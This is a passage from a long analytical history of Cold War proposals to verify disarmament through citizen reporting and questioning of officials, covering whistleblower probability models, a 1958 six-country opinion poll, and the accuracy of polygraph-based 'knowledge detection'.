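One value of n is 40,000, the workforce needed to build 400 missiles in two years. The other is 6, the number of men who could operate one of Team B's weapons. The two values of p in the table are purely illustrative.

| People who know (n) | Chance of a report if p = 0.001 | Chance of a report if p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | practically 100 percent | 33 percent |
| 6 | 0.6 percent | 0.006 percent |

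If 40,000 people know the secret, exposure is practically certain even if only one in 1,000 would reveal it. If only one in 100,000 would, the plotters have about a two-in-three chance of avoiding exposure. If only six people know, they will probably keep the secret in either case.

When p is small, the chance of at least one report depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of reports. For a 95 percent chance, that number must be about three. That takes about 3,000 people who know if p is one in a thousand, but 300,000 if p is one in a hundred thousand, which is more than seven times the workforce for 400 missiles.

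Nobody has measured p for a disarmament treaty, but *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar model to estimate it for three secrets that insiders exposed in the United States: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. The estimates ranged from about 4 to about 245 chances in a million per person per year. For 40,000 people over two years, the simple model gives about a 28 percent chance of at least one report at the lowest estimate, and a report is practically certain at the highest.

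Grimes chose cautious figures by counting whole staffs, even though many employees could not have known the secret. His estimates are therefore probably too low for people who do know, but this makes them easier to compare with Melman's whole workforce. However, all three secrets eventually came out, and including secrets that nobody ever exposed would lower the estimates. The insiders in these cases also had no treaty directing them to report to an international body, and Melman would have expected such a treaty to make people more willing to come forward.

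### Workers who do not know

In the formula, n is the number of people who know about the violation, who may be a small part of the workforce. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, reports that the American atomic bomb program employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and that many employees found out what they had been working on when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

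Portnoy had the same doubt about missile workers. He thought that in the Soviet Union especially few of them might understand what they were making, and quoted the American negotiator Arthur Dean's remark that even high officials there knew only part of the picture.

But the atomic bomb program leaked more than its reputation suggests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, security officers investigated over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people. That is more than one case for every hundred employees at the program's peak. Most seem to have been accidental. An inspectorate with a well-known address might have heard about some of these leaks, which is encouraging for Melman's scheme.

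Inspectors would also have needed to work out which reports mattered. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. A true report can look just as unpromising. If inspectors confirm only a fraction q of true reports, the chance that each person who knows will expose the project falls from p to p × q. If 40,000 people know, p is one in 100,000 and inspectors confirm one true report in ten, the overall chance of exposure falls from 33 percent to about 4 percent.

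### Shared loyalty and fear

The formula does not account for the kind of shared loyalty that had protected the Haganah. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the official history of the atomic bomb program attributed the program's security largely to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. Fear of the secret police can keep just as many people silent.

Suppose that loyalty or fear silences everybody in nine secret projects out of ten. In the tenth, each of the 40,000 people who know has one chance in a thousand of reporting it. Averaged over all ten projects, each person's chance is one in ten thousand, and putting that average into the formula gives a 98 percent chance of exposure. The real chance is only 10 percent, and adding more workers can't raise it above that.

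A government could also staff a secret project with soldiers. Melman pointed out in a footnote that the armed forces of large countries now had many of the same technical skills as civilian society, and that military discipline could help in running a secret production system. Thousands of soldiers might know about such a project without any of them reporting it.

### Small groups with existing weapons

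Hidden weapons are the worst case for the scheme once they are in place. Melman's best chance of a leak would come earlier, while people were moving the weapons and falsifying the records. After that, the chance of a leak would grow only slowly. At the highest rate Grimes estimated, six people guarding a weapon for twenty years would have about a 3 percent chance of producing a report. The original equations had implied that exposure could become less likely as the people who knew a secret died. Grimes (2016) fixed this error in *Correction*, so the chance of exposure by a given date can only grow as the date gets later.

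Inspection by the people is most useful when a treaty leaves both sides with large arsenals. Portnoy considered an agreement that left the United States and the Soviet Union with more than 1,500 missiles each. Neither could upset the balance without building many more, which would take many thousands of people. Inspection by the people is least useful when a handful of hidden weapons would be decisive. If a treaty abolished nuclear weapons altogether, a few scientists and politicians might defeat it by putting together three or four warheads small enough to deliver in suitcases.

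### The Soviet sphere

Melman conceded his scheme might contribute little in the Soviet Union and its allied countries. He doubted an opinion poll there could reveal how people would behave, because polling depends on people being able to form their own political opinions, express them, and criticize the government without fear of serious reprisal. He believed these conditions existed in the Soviet system only to a rather limited degree, at best. Unless this changed, inspection there would have to depend almost entirely on the inspectorate's own monitoring.

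He still hoped that this could change. The presence of international inspectors might make some public support possible, and their repeated invitations to cooperate might help create an environment in which people could accept. But people would have to feel fairly safe before they accepted, and they would have little reason to feel safe until others had accepted and come to no harm. A few successful reports might encourage more people to come forward, but a few arrests would discourage them.

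Rotblat later made a stronger argument of this kind about Saddam Hussein's Iraq. He imagined that nearly every country had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons and make reporting a legal duty. If Iraq refused to sign, other countries would assume that it wanted the bomb and impose sanctions and strict import controls. If it signed, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. But this argument relies on a large group of countries putting pressure on one outsider. In 1958 the Soviet Union led a bloc and was one of the two powers whose agreement mattered most.

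Soviet leaders also had strong reasons to refuse. Finkelstein (1962) argued in *Arms inspection* that Soviet military strength depended far more on secrecy than Western strength did, and that secrecy was essential to Communist systems of government. In effect, the West was asking the Soviet Union to transform its closed system for the sake of disarmament. Melman's scheme would have required even more than access to factories, because an international body would use Soviet radio to tell Soviet citizens to report on their own government. A government that sincerely allowed this would already have become much more open, but one that agreed only on paper could pass the postal test by delivering every letter and rely on fear to keep people from writing.

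This greatly weakens the case for a broad treaty between the two blocs, because both sides would accept the same clauses even though they worked better on one side than on the other. Suppose that p were one in a thousand in the United States and one in a hundred thousand in the Soviet Union. A secret project known to 40,000 people would almost certainly be exposed in the United States, but would have only about a one in three chance of being exposed in the Soviet Union. Americans who distrusted the Soviet government could reasonably object to those terms.

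If Soviet citizens stayed silent, inspectors there would have to rely on physical inspection, despite its gaps. Secret production would remain risky, but the claim that inspectors could make it extremely difficult is much weaker for the Soviet Union than for the United States.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to a ban on bomb and missile tests, because instruments can detect most tests without help from Soviet citizens. A ban on production depends much more on whether those citizens could safely report what they knew.

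## Would people have reported violations? The six-country poll of March 1958

Inspection by the people could work only if people who knew of a violation were willing to report it. No disarmament treaty with such inspection existed, so Evan could only ask people what they thought they would do. In March 1958 interviewers put his questions to 3,629 people in six countries. George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates conducted the interviews in the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and India between 7 and 13 March. The research department of the newspaper *Yomiuri* conducted those in Japan, finishing on 29 March.

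### The three questions

The interviewers first asked whether people would favor or oppose a worldwide organization that would make regular inspections to ensure that no nation made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles. They named Russia and the United States in the question. They then asked whether, if this organization existed, people would favor or oppose "making it each person's duty to report any attempt to secretly make" such weapons. This duty was central to Melman's scheme. Finally, they asked people whether they themselves would report to the organization's office in their country if they knew that "someone" there "was attempting to secretly make forbidden weapons".

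Evan expected support to fall from each question to the next. Favoring inspection in the abstract requires nothing of people. A duty to report might require them to give damaging evidence against a friend, a neighbor or their own government. Promising to do so personally would be harder still, because it could set loyalty to the nation against loyalty to a body above it. He also expected the answers to be related, so he gave each person a score from zero to three, with one point for every yes. The last column of the table shows the percentage who scored three.

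| Country | People interviewed | Favor inspection (%) | Favor a duty to report (%) | Would report (%) | Yes to all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 | 72 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 | 71 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 | 57 |
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 56 |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 | 44 |

Majorities in five of the six countries favored inspection and were prepared to cooperate with it. Melman concluded that this was true of all six, but in Britain only half said they would report a violation, and fewer than half said yes to all three questions. Some of the other British respondents answered "don't know" rather than no, but the result is still far from the "large majority within each nation" that Portnoy later described.

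British support fell most sharply, by 18 points, between the question about inspection and the one about a duty to report violations. It fell only four more points when interviewers asked people whether they would report violations themselves. Many Britons who favored inspection apparently disliked the obligation to report. In West Germany, 86 percent favored the duty, but only 73 percent said they would report violations.

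### Who the interviewers reached

The Japanese, Indian, French and West German samples were small enough that, even if they had been perfectly random, their results could be off by up to about six percentage points by chance. The figure is about three points for Britain and between two and three for the United States. None of the samples was perfectly random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

In Britain, France, West Germany and Japan, the polling organizations used quotas. Each interviewer had to find a set number of people in groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex and occupation, but could usually choose whom to approach. This favors people who are easy to find and happy to talk. People willing to discuss secret weapons with a stranger may also be more willing than most to report them. The American interviewers had less choice because they had to start at a given point and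 follow a set direction from house to house.

The Japanese sample was particularly unrepresentative. College graduates made up 43 percent of it, and it had too few people over fifty, people from the countryside and manual workers. Among the 47 manual workers, 92 percent said they would report a violation, compared with 81 percent of nonmanual workers. But more than half of the manual workers were fishermen, whom Evan thought especially aware of the dangers of radioactive fallout, so the group's answers are a poor guide to what Japanese factory workers would have said or whether a more representative sample would have shown higher support.

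The Indian interviews covered only Delhi and the states of Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal, which together held about a quarter of India's population. The pollsters drew names from electoral registers that listed relatively few women, and only 61 of the 250 people interviewed were women. Sixty-nine percent of the men said they would report a violation, compared with 44 percent of the women. Weighting men and women equally would lower the overall share who said they would report from 63 percent to about 57 percent, and the share saying yes to all three questions from 60 percent to about 52 percent. These corrected figures are still rough because they rest on so few women.

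### Why did Americans become more willing?

American support rose from 70 percent for inspection to 73 percent for a duty to report and 80 percent for reporting in person, the reverse of what Evan had predicted. He called the United States the one notable exception. The Japanese figures also rose at the last step, from 80 to 83 percent, but in a sample of 200 this is a difference of only about six people. The American sample was large enough that the rise there was probably not due to chance.

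Evan looked for the reason in remarks people volunteered to the interviewers. Americans who opposed inspection often said the Russians could not be trusted. Those who promised to report a violation mostly talked about obeying the law, with comments such as "If it's a law, it's a citizen's duty to report". People in the other countries made such remarks much less often. Evan therefore thought Americans placed an unusually high value on obeying the law, and cited James Bryce, who had observed the same in the nineteenth century.

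This would explain how people could dislike the organization and still promise to help it. Nearly a quarter of the Americans said they would report a violation but did not say yes to both of the other questions. They may have meant that they would obey a law they would not have chosen. But the interviewers did not mention a law when they asked people what they would do, so respondents who mentioned one had presumably taken the idea from the question about duty.

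Evan did not consider another explanation. An American asked in 1958 about "someone" secretly making forbidden weapons might well have imagined a criminal or a foreign agent. Reporting such a person would be patriotic, even for someone who did not want international inspectors in the country. The party figures fit this explanation a little better than they fit enthusiasm for world institutions, since 85 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats said they would report. The poll cannot show which explanation is right because nobody asked the respondents whom they had in mind.

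### Scientists and Legionnaires

Evan hoped his questions would measure "supranationalism", the belief that individuals have rights and duties towards something larger than their nation. To test this, he put the questions to two New York groups that he expected to disagree. One consisted of 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for international control of atomic weapons for more than ten years. The other consisted of 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organization that stressed patriotism and military preparedness.

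The scientists and the Legionnaires disagreed most about inspection, which 97 percent of the scientists and 53 percent of the Legionnaires favored. They were closer on the two questions about reporting, which mattered most to Melman. A duty to report violations was supported by 78 percent of the scientists and 59 percent of the Legionnaires, and 84 percent of the scientists and 59 percent of the Legionnaires said they would report one themselves. Overall, 78 percent of the scientists and 34 percent of the Legionnaires said yes to all three questions. Every country in the poll fell between those two figures, so Evan treated them as the upper and lower limits of his scale.

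But the scale works poorly for the question about reporting. The Legionnaires were supposed to represent its nationalist end, but they were more willing to report violations than the British public was. Like the American public, they were also slightly more willing to report violations than to favor an inspection organization. Evan conceded that many people had probably not been thinking about supranational loyalty. They may have judged an unfamiliar proposal by familiar ideas, such as wanting peace or doing one's legal duty.

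People's motives for reporting need not matter for Melman's purposes, since an inspectorate can use a report from a patriot as well as one from a believer in world government. But motives do matter when patriots would support the violation. If the army ran a secret missile program, a person who reports violations out of loyalty to the country might protect it, while someone who reports out of respect for international law might report it.

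### The people who would build the weapons

A secret weapons program would employ a particular set of people, and the general public's views are useful only as far as those people share them. Evan paid special attention to scientists and engineers because they were the most likely to recognize a violation. The six samples included 51 of them, of whom 84 percent said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of other respondents. Sixty-seven percent of the scientists and engineers said yes to all three questions, compared with 55 percent of the others.

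Evan suggested that scientists knew more about the destructive power of nuclear weapons and were used to working across national borders. This is plausible, but he combined people from all six countries without showing how many came from each, so the difference could partly reflect where they lived. Among the whole Japanese sample, 83 percent said they would report and 72 percent said yes to everything. A group of 51 containing many Japanese graduates would therefore score highly even if its members held the same views as other people in their countries. Changing just eight answers would also bring the 84 percent down to the level of the general public.

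Manual workers would make up much of the workforce for a missile program. They were somewhat less willing to report than nonmanual workers in the United States, Britain, West Germany and India, and more willing in France and Japan. The lowest figure was 47 percent, for British manual workers. The figure for American manual workers was 78 percent.

Political party made little difference in most places. In Britain, 52 percent of Conservative voters and 55 percent of Labour voters said they would report. The gap was much wider in India, where 65 percent of Congress supporters and 81 percent of those who backed the Praja Socialists, the Communists or independents said they would. The second Indian group contained only 21 people, however. The French pollsters did not ask about party. The general lack of a party divide is mildly encouraging for Melman, since it suggests that plotters could not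 protect a secret simply by hiring supporters of one of the main parties.

### Fear of war

Evan included a question about how worried people were about a world war in which countries used atomic and hydrogen bombs. He expected worry to increase support for inspection. In every country, the more worried people were, the more likely they were to say they would report a violation and to say yes to all three questions.

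He then ranked the countries by the percentage who were "very worried" and compared this with their order in the table. Japan came first in both rankings. West Germany was second in support but fourth in worry. Each of the other four countries was one place apart: India and France were second and third in worry, and Britain and the United States were fifth and sixth. Evan said that the two orders corresponded closely but did not calculate how closely. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

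ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77. A perfect match would give 1, and unrelated rankings would give about 0.

Of the 720 ways to order six countries, 37 would match the worry ranking at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a match about one time in twenty. Small changes could also weaken the result. India, France and the United States are only four points apart in the table, and giving Indian men and women equal weight moves India from third place to fifth, which lowers ρ to 0.49 if the worry ranking stays the same. The pattern within each country is much better evidence of a link than the comparison between countries.

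Evan explained the order of support by the countries' histories. Japan and Germany had lost World War II, and the Japanese remembered Hiroshima. Britain had won and now had nuclear weapons, which might make its people feel safe. He acknowledged that such explanations would be "at best merely plausible" without other data, and thought the answers to the worry question provided some. Those answers support his explanation least for West Germany. He attributed German support partly to the country's vulnerability to a Soviet invasion, but West Germans ranked only fourth in worry.

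Evan inferred that support for inspection would grow if people became more afraid of war, unless they turned to collective military security instead. The exception matters because Melman expected fear to motivate cheating. People who fear nuclear weapons in general may want to expose anyone who builds them, but people who fear that the other side is secretly rearming may think their own country needs missiles too. Evan asked only about the fear of nuclear war, so his results cannot show whether people would expose or support secret weapons-building at home once a treaty was in force and they suspected the enemy of breaking it.

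### "Someone" and the government

The poll's most serious weakness is that interviewers asked about "someone" without telling people that this person might be working for their government. Melman considered evasion by a government the greater danger. In a footnote, Portnoy criticized the questionnaire as poorly designed because nobody could tell how many people had understood the question to include officials.

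Someone who reports a private gang making bombs is helping the police and will probably have the neighbors' sympathy, but someone who reports a government program to an international office is giving foreigners what the government regards as a military secret. Informants would have to believe that the treaty mattered more than their leaders' judgment of what the country needed, and they might lose their jobs or go to prison. Because of this conflict, Evan expected fewer people to promise to report violations than to favor inspection, but the wording of the question allowed people to answer without considering it.

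Melman could have tested how much the wording mattered without interviewing more people. He could have asked half of the Americans about "someone" making the weapons and the other half about the government making them. With about 800 people in each half, a difference of five points would have been hard to attribute to chance. If 80 percent had said they would report "someone" and 75 percent had said they would report the government, his case would have been much stronger. If only 20 percent had said they would report the government, he would have known that most of the people willing to report violations would not do so in the case he feared most.

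The question made reporting easy in other ways too. People had to imagine that they "knew" of a violation, whereas a real worker might only have a suspicion about an odd machine part. The question included neither the risk of punishment for reporting nor any protection from it. The question about duty also specified no consequences for ignoring that duty. *Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals* (Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues, 1982) summarizes a 1962 version of Melman's proposal that would have made failure to report punishable. The 1958 answers do not show that people would have supported that stronger rule.

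### From an answer to a report

Evan was careful about predicting behavior, because he thought an opinion is a better guide to action when the person holds it strongly and considers it important. Most of his respondents had probably never thought about reporting violations to an international body before an interviewer raised it, so he assumed their views were fairly weak. He had no direct evidence of this, because he could include only four questions about opinions and none about how strongly people held them.

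Evan nevertheless gave two reasons for optimism. First, the answers seemed to reflect deeper commitments to peace and to supranational ideals, though his own results from the Legionnaires had weakened that interpretation. Second, a treaty would make reporting a legal duty, and social scientists had found that support for a measure tends to increase once it becomes law. This second point is a good reason to expect more reports of private violations, but Evan made an exception for governments that tried to undermine the agreement, which would include any government building missiles in secret.

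Melman also accepted that fewer people would act than said they would. He argued that if even half of those who favored inspection by the people acted, they would provide "massive support" against secret arming. Half of those who said they would report violations would be 40 percent of the American public and 25 percent of the British.

Melman could have allowed for a far greater drop. If only one in every 500 Britons who promised to report a violation actually did so, each person who knew of one would have one chance in a thousand of reporting it. Exposure of a large project would still be very likely if a few thousand people knew about it and decided independently whether to report it.

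Taking "half" literally gives implausible results. If everybody who knew a secret had a 25 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be 82 percent with six people and about 95 percent with eleven. Governments keep secrets among far larger groups. The highest rate of exposure that Grimes estimated from real conspiracies, taken over two years, is roughly 1/500 of that 25 percent. The comparison is loose, but it suggests the poll figures are useless as estimates of how often people would report, even after Melman's discount.

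A deeper problem is that plotters would not recruit a cross-section of the public. One American in five, or roughly 20 million adults, did not promise to report a violation, and the plotters needed 40,000 workers at most. They could not be sure who would report them, and the shortage of some skills would limit their choice. But they could look for people with strong nationalist views, prefer serving soldiers, and dismiss anyone who asked too many questions. Successful screening would make the national average a poorer guide to how people inside the project would behave.

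Melman went further, saying the poll showed the kind of public support for reporting that could have frustrated the secret arming in Weimar Germany and Palestine. But people there were deciding whether to betray a cause many of them considered vital to their nation, while the respondents in 1958 were thinking about an imaginary weapon made by an unnamed person for no stated reason. Many members of the Haganah might have said they opposed secret weapons in general and still have hidden a mortar for a neighbor.

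The poll is evidence against the objection that most people in these countries would have thought it shameful to report on a fellow citizen, which would have made the proposal hopeless. In five of the six countries, a clear majority told interviewers the opposite. It is therefore reasonable to think that a government could have made reporting a legal duty without a public revolt, at least if people expected other countries to do the same.

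### Later surveys and the missing Soviet answers

Johan Galtung, who had proposed putting a radio in every household, conducted a similar survey in Norway in 1964. According to Portnoy, an overwhelming percentage of Norwegians favored inspection by the people and said they would cooperate personally. Galtung's study appears in the second volume of *Essays in Peace Research* as "Popular Inspection of Disarmament Processes". It strengthens the evidence that the idea appealed to people in democracies, and it shows that support continued after the spring of 1958. But Norway was another Western country with a free press and an elected government, so the main gap in the evidence remains.

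Evan had wanted to include the Soviet Union and its allies but could not get access to their people. Portnoy saw no reason to assume that Soviet citizens would be less favorable, and pointed out that they had a strong tradition of helping to enforce the law. But he was thinking of people's patrols and neighborhood courts, in which citizens helped the state discipline other citizens. A person could take part in those enthusiastically and still be horrified or terrified by the idea of reporting the state to foreigners.

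The evidence came from seven countries, none of them Communist. Portnoy acknowledged that it was limited, but still took it to suggest a general willingness "throughout the world". When Rotblat revived the proposal in 1992, the only opinion poll he cited was Evan's.

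## How was questioning people supposed to reveal a violation?

Bohn's inspectors would question people who should know about a violation because of their jobs, and look for signs that they were hiding something. A Soviet engineer who would never dare write to the inspectorate might still give a secret away when an inspector asked about it.

*An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964), an Institute for Defense Analyses report for the Pentagon, traced the idea to a RAND memorandum that Bohn wrote in January 1956. Rotblat also dated it to 1956, so Bohn very probably had the idea before Melman's project began. In *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal *Daedalus*, the physicist Bernard Feld credited Bohn with the first systematic appraisal of non-physical inspection and listed Melman's inspection by the people among the applications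 that others had suggested since.

### Whom to question

Orlansky suggested that the method might work in the Soviet Union if a treaty gave inspectors access to leading scientists, officers and political figures whose positions let them know about new weapons, nuclear tests or troop movements. Most of these people would be easy to identify. Inspectors would question some of them regularly, probably choosing them at random. If the answers suggested a violation, the inspectors would ask to visit the place concerned. With this method, they could make fewer visits without losing confidence in the treaty, and would not have to travel all over the country looking for something suspicious.

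Questioning might also reveal things that inspectors could not learn by visiting a site. Some officials know their government's plans, which leave little physical evidence. A scientist might know about a weapon too new for the inspectors' instruments to recognize, or a test too small for their monitoring stations to detect. Feld thought such methods worth studying because physical inspection and checks of records were poor ways to find weapons hidden before a treaty began or research that might lead to a breakthrough.

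In principle, questioning could expose even the small conspiracies that were the worst case for Melman's scheme. Suppose six people know about a hidden missile and inspectors question all of them. If each independently has a 70 percent chance of giving the secret away, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.3⁶, or more than 99.9 percent.

Inspectors would have trouble getting those six people onto the list. They could easily find a minister or the head of a laboratory, but not the sergeant guarding a warehouse. Orlansky pointed out that leaders would not need to lie if their subordinates kept them ignorant of the violation. A government could therefore let its best-known officials answer honestly while people the inspectors had never heard of carried out the violation. RAND's summary of Bohn's 1960 paper mentions people "at various levels". Questioning them would make this harder to arrange,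 but inspectors would have many more people to question.

Feld suggested a census of specialists to show whether a significant part of the scientific community had disappeared from civilian work. He saw that the census could miss people who had gone straight from university into a secret laboratory, since other scientists would not know them. To find them, inspectors might need complete records of what advanced students had studied and some way to trace those students afterwards. Melman made a more modest proposal, to sample professional registers and alumni lists.

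Bowen went further in a 1963 article on Soviet research in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Portnoy reports that he proposed having the international authority regularly interrogate key people, particularly prominent scientists and engineers. Bowen thought that some researchers, whatever their nationality, felt they were serving their own curiosity or a worldwide scientific community more than any government. He therefore expected at least a few to be weak links in a large secret project, unless the authorities had frightened them or chosen them for their fanaticism, and he believed fanatics were seldom very creative.

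Bowen was too hopeful about scientists' independence. The Manhattan Project recruited many of the most creative physicists alive, and most of them kept its secrets because they thought the work was necessary. His point is weaker for a project that scientists think will save their country than for one they think is pointless. Prominent scientists would still be good people to question, since the inspectors would know who they were and would notice if they vanished.

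### Refusal and silence

Questioning people requires a different kind of treaty right from visiting a factory, because a government cannot make an official answer honestly in the way it can open a building to inspectors. American polygraph examiners usually asked people to sign a statement that they were taking the test voluntarily, and Orlansky doubted that anyone could effectively examine a person who refused to cooperate. In the United States, the constitutional protection against self-incrimination would also limit what a treaty could demand.

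The treaty would have to define how inspectors should interpret a refusal to answer. Suppose that 10 officials out of 1,000 know of a violation and all refuse to answer, while 5 percent of the others also refuse because they resent the questions or have private matters to hide. The inspectors would face about 60 refusals, about 50 of them from innocent people. If they treated every refusal as evidence of cheating, they would accuse governments that had kept the treaty, but if they ignored refusals, the ten who knew could conceal the violation by not answering. Inspectors would do better to treat a refusal as a reason to look more closely at where the person worked. Ten refusals from the same design bureau would be much more suspicious than ten from across the government.

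According to Portnoy, Bohn also suggested national laws that would make it a crime not to report a violation. This was harsher than the duty to report in Melman's General Report, which had no stated penalty. Such a law might help an official who wanted to talk, because they could say they had no legal choice. But Portnoy thought that people whose government required them both to report a secret and to keep it would probably do nothing. The government breaking the treaty would also be responsible for prosecuting people who failed to report it. And anyone who had kept quiet for a year would have to confess to a crime to come forward, so the law would need to forgive late reports.

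Besides questioning people, Bohn wanted the inspectorate to keep telephone offices throughout the participating countries to take anonymous reports. Even if the police tapped the lines, they might hear what a caller said without learning who was speaking. Calling anonymously would be safer than signing a letter, but the inspectors might be unable to call back and ask which building the caller meant.

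These offices made Bohn's scheme more like Melman's than it first appears, since both would have accepted reports from volunteers, and gave it the same problems. Bohn recognized that mistaken or malicious people might flood the inspectorate with false reports, and that ambiguous reports might set off repeated international crises. Portnoy complained that neither Bohn nor the other advocates who noticed these problems had tried to solve them.

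### Knowledge detection and the polygraph

In later versions of the proposal, Bohn called this questioning "knowledge detection". The term appears in the title of a paper he wrote, which Lockheed Electronics issued in January 1961, and Orlansky used it as a section heading. The term fits because inspectors would want to find out what people knew, whether or not those people had done anything wrong. Orlansky discussed knowledge detection alongside "truth detection", which the physiologist Ralph Gerard proposed in 1961. Gerard wanted statesmen to prove their sincerity by taking polygraph tests run by technicians from an opposing country or the United Nations.

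In 1960 Jay Orear, who had written the Columbia paper on bomb tests for Melman, co-wrote a study of non-physical inspection. One of his three co-authors was Joseph Kubis, a psychologist at Fordham University who experimented with polygraphs.

Inspectors could question people without any machine, but Feld listed several possible aids, including polygraphs, long psychological interviews, drugs and hypnosis. He thought they deserved study partly because so little was known about them, but he warned that constitutions and the ordinary standards of civilized countries would restrict their use. Orlansky found no "magic way to the truth" in drugs, which may make people talk more but also make them confused and suggestible.

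The polygraph of the time had a rubber tube around the chest to record breathing, a cuff on the arm to record blood pressure and pulse, and electrodes on the hand to measure the skin's resistance to a small electric current. The examiner prepared yes-or-no questions and went over them with the person beforehand to prevent misunderstandings. During the test, pens drew the bodily responses on a moving roll of paper. The examiner then compared the responses to the important questions with those to harmless ones. Consistently stronger responses to the important questions suggested an attempt to deceive.

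But the machine recorded only that someone had reacted. The examiner had to decide why, and an innocent person might be angry, embarrassed or afraid of the test. This would be a particular problem with senior officials, who know many military secrets that a treaty would allow them to keep. An officer might react strongly to a question about missiles because the answer involved one of these secrets.

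### How accurate was it?

Orlansky completed his report in July 1962. The Pentagon classified it as secret and released it in May 1964 with some passages removed. His main conclusion was that nobody knew how well the polygraph worked. Military and security agencies had carried out about 200,000 examinations in ten years without compiling the results in a form that would settle the question. He made nine visits to five government organizations in search of data. Some examiners told him that other evidence had confirmed 95 to 97 percent of their judgments, but none offered him records to inspect.

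The Army's military police supplied figures for 4,622 examinations, most of which concerned crimes. The examiners thought they saw deception in 1,302 of them. About 53 percent of these cases led to a confession or admission during the examination, and further investigation confirmed another 20 percent. The police could not substantiate the remaining 358. Some of those people may have been guilty, but many may have been telling the truth.

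Published claims of accuracy could also be misleading. Fred Inbau and John Reid, who wrote the standard textbook, reported a figure of 95.6 percent from 4,280 cases. Orlansky found that this was the share of cases in which the examiner reached a definite conclusion. Confessions confirmed 809 of those conclusions, or 19 percent of all cases.

Laboratory experiments gave clearer results because the experimenter knew who was lying. In the studies Orlansky reviewed, examiners were right in about 70 to 100 percent of cases, with a median of about 92 percent, and he concluded that the polygraph could be about 90 percent accurate in experiments. Many examiners dismissed such work because a student pretending to be a thief has much less to fear than a real suspect. Officials hiding a missile program would have even more at stake, but nobody had tested how that would affect their responses.

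Scientists who testified to Congress in 1964 gave a lower estimate, which the journalist Stanley Meisler (1964) put at perhaps 70 percent in *Lie Detectors*. They agreed that polygraphs did better than chance.

### A thousand officials

Even a test that is 90 percent accurate will flag mostly innocent people when very few people have anything to hide. Suppose that inspectors question 1,000 officials, 10 of whom know of a violation and deny it, and that the test is right 90 percent of the time for both liars and truth-tellers. It will flag 9 of the 10 who know, along with 99 of the other 990, who are innocent. Of the 108 officials flagged, 11 out of every 12 will be innocent.

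The table compares this with a test that is right 70 percent of the time and with one that produces far fewer false alarms. The last row uses a 2 percent rate that Orlansky found in two older reports by polygraph examiners.

| Chance of catching someone who knows | Chance of a false alarm | Suspicious results among the 10 who know | Suspicious results among the 990 others | Share of suspicious results that are correct |
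|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 7 | 297 | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 90% | 2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |

The last row is probably too favorable. Examiners in criminal cases often know about other evidence against a suspect, and Orlansky warned that nobody could tell how much this had helped them. Inspectors looking for a violation that nobody had yet noticed would have no such evidence.

The total number of suspicious results would not help the inspectors much either. A 90 percent accurate test of 1,000 officials would produce about 100 false alarms in a country that was keeping the treaty, and about 108 suspicious results in the country where 10 officials knew of a violation. Chance alone would often shift the total by 10 in either direction, so the inspectors could not tell the two countries apart by counting.

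One real program produced far fewer accusations. A private research organization that worked for one of the armed services offered its employees a polygraph examination every six months to detect and deter leaks of classified information. It conducted 4,573 examinations over eight years. Examiners reported 27 cases to the security office, which found grounds to dismiss 7 people and let the other 20 keep their jobs and clearances. The program shows that examiners can report few enough people for investigators to handle. But nobody knew how many employees had leaked information and passed, so it does not show that the examinations worked.

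### Why it helps to question several people

Orlansky thought that searching a group for knowledge of a violation was in some ways easier than deciding whether one suspect was guilty. A criminal investigator needs a very reliable answer about a particular person, while an inspector needs only a lead and can wait until several people react to the same question before asking to visit a site.

Suppose that the 1,000 officials work in 100 offices of ten people each, and that the ten who know of the violation share an office. The inspectors investigate any office in which at least five people give suspicious results. If the test is 90 percent accurate and its errors are independent, an innocent office has only about one chance in 600 of being investigated. The inspectors would almost certainly find the guilty office and would probably investigate none of the 99 innocent ones, whereas acting on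 each person's result separately would produce about 99 false alarms.

A less accurate test gains less from this. At 70 percent accuracy, about 15 innocent offices would have at least five suspicious results. If the inspectors raised the threshold to seven, they would investigate only about one innocent office, but they would miss the guilty one about a third of the time. They would do even worse if the ten people worked in ten different offices, because each person's colleagues would know nothing.

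The calculation also assumes that one person's result does not affect another's. But colleagues may all react to a badly worded question, to a question that touches on a lawful secret they share, or to the examiner. In one experiment with 40 college students, skin responses were stronger when a Black person ran the instrument than when a white person did. Soviet officials in the same office might similarly all react to an American examiner.

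Repeating the test on the same person is a weaker check than asking somebody else. Meisler described a young bank vice president who failed a question about stealing from the bank or its customers four times, and finally confessed to taking $1,000. Auditors found nothing missing. A psychiatrist concluded that the man felt guilty about money matters involving his wife and mother, who were both customers. Repeating the test did not correct the error because whatever made him react the first time was still there on the fourth. The case also shows that a failed test can persuade an innocent person to admit to something that never happened, so inspectors would need to be cautious about an official's confession.

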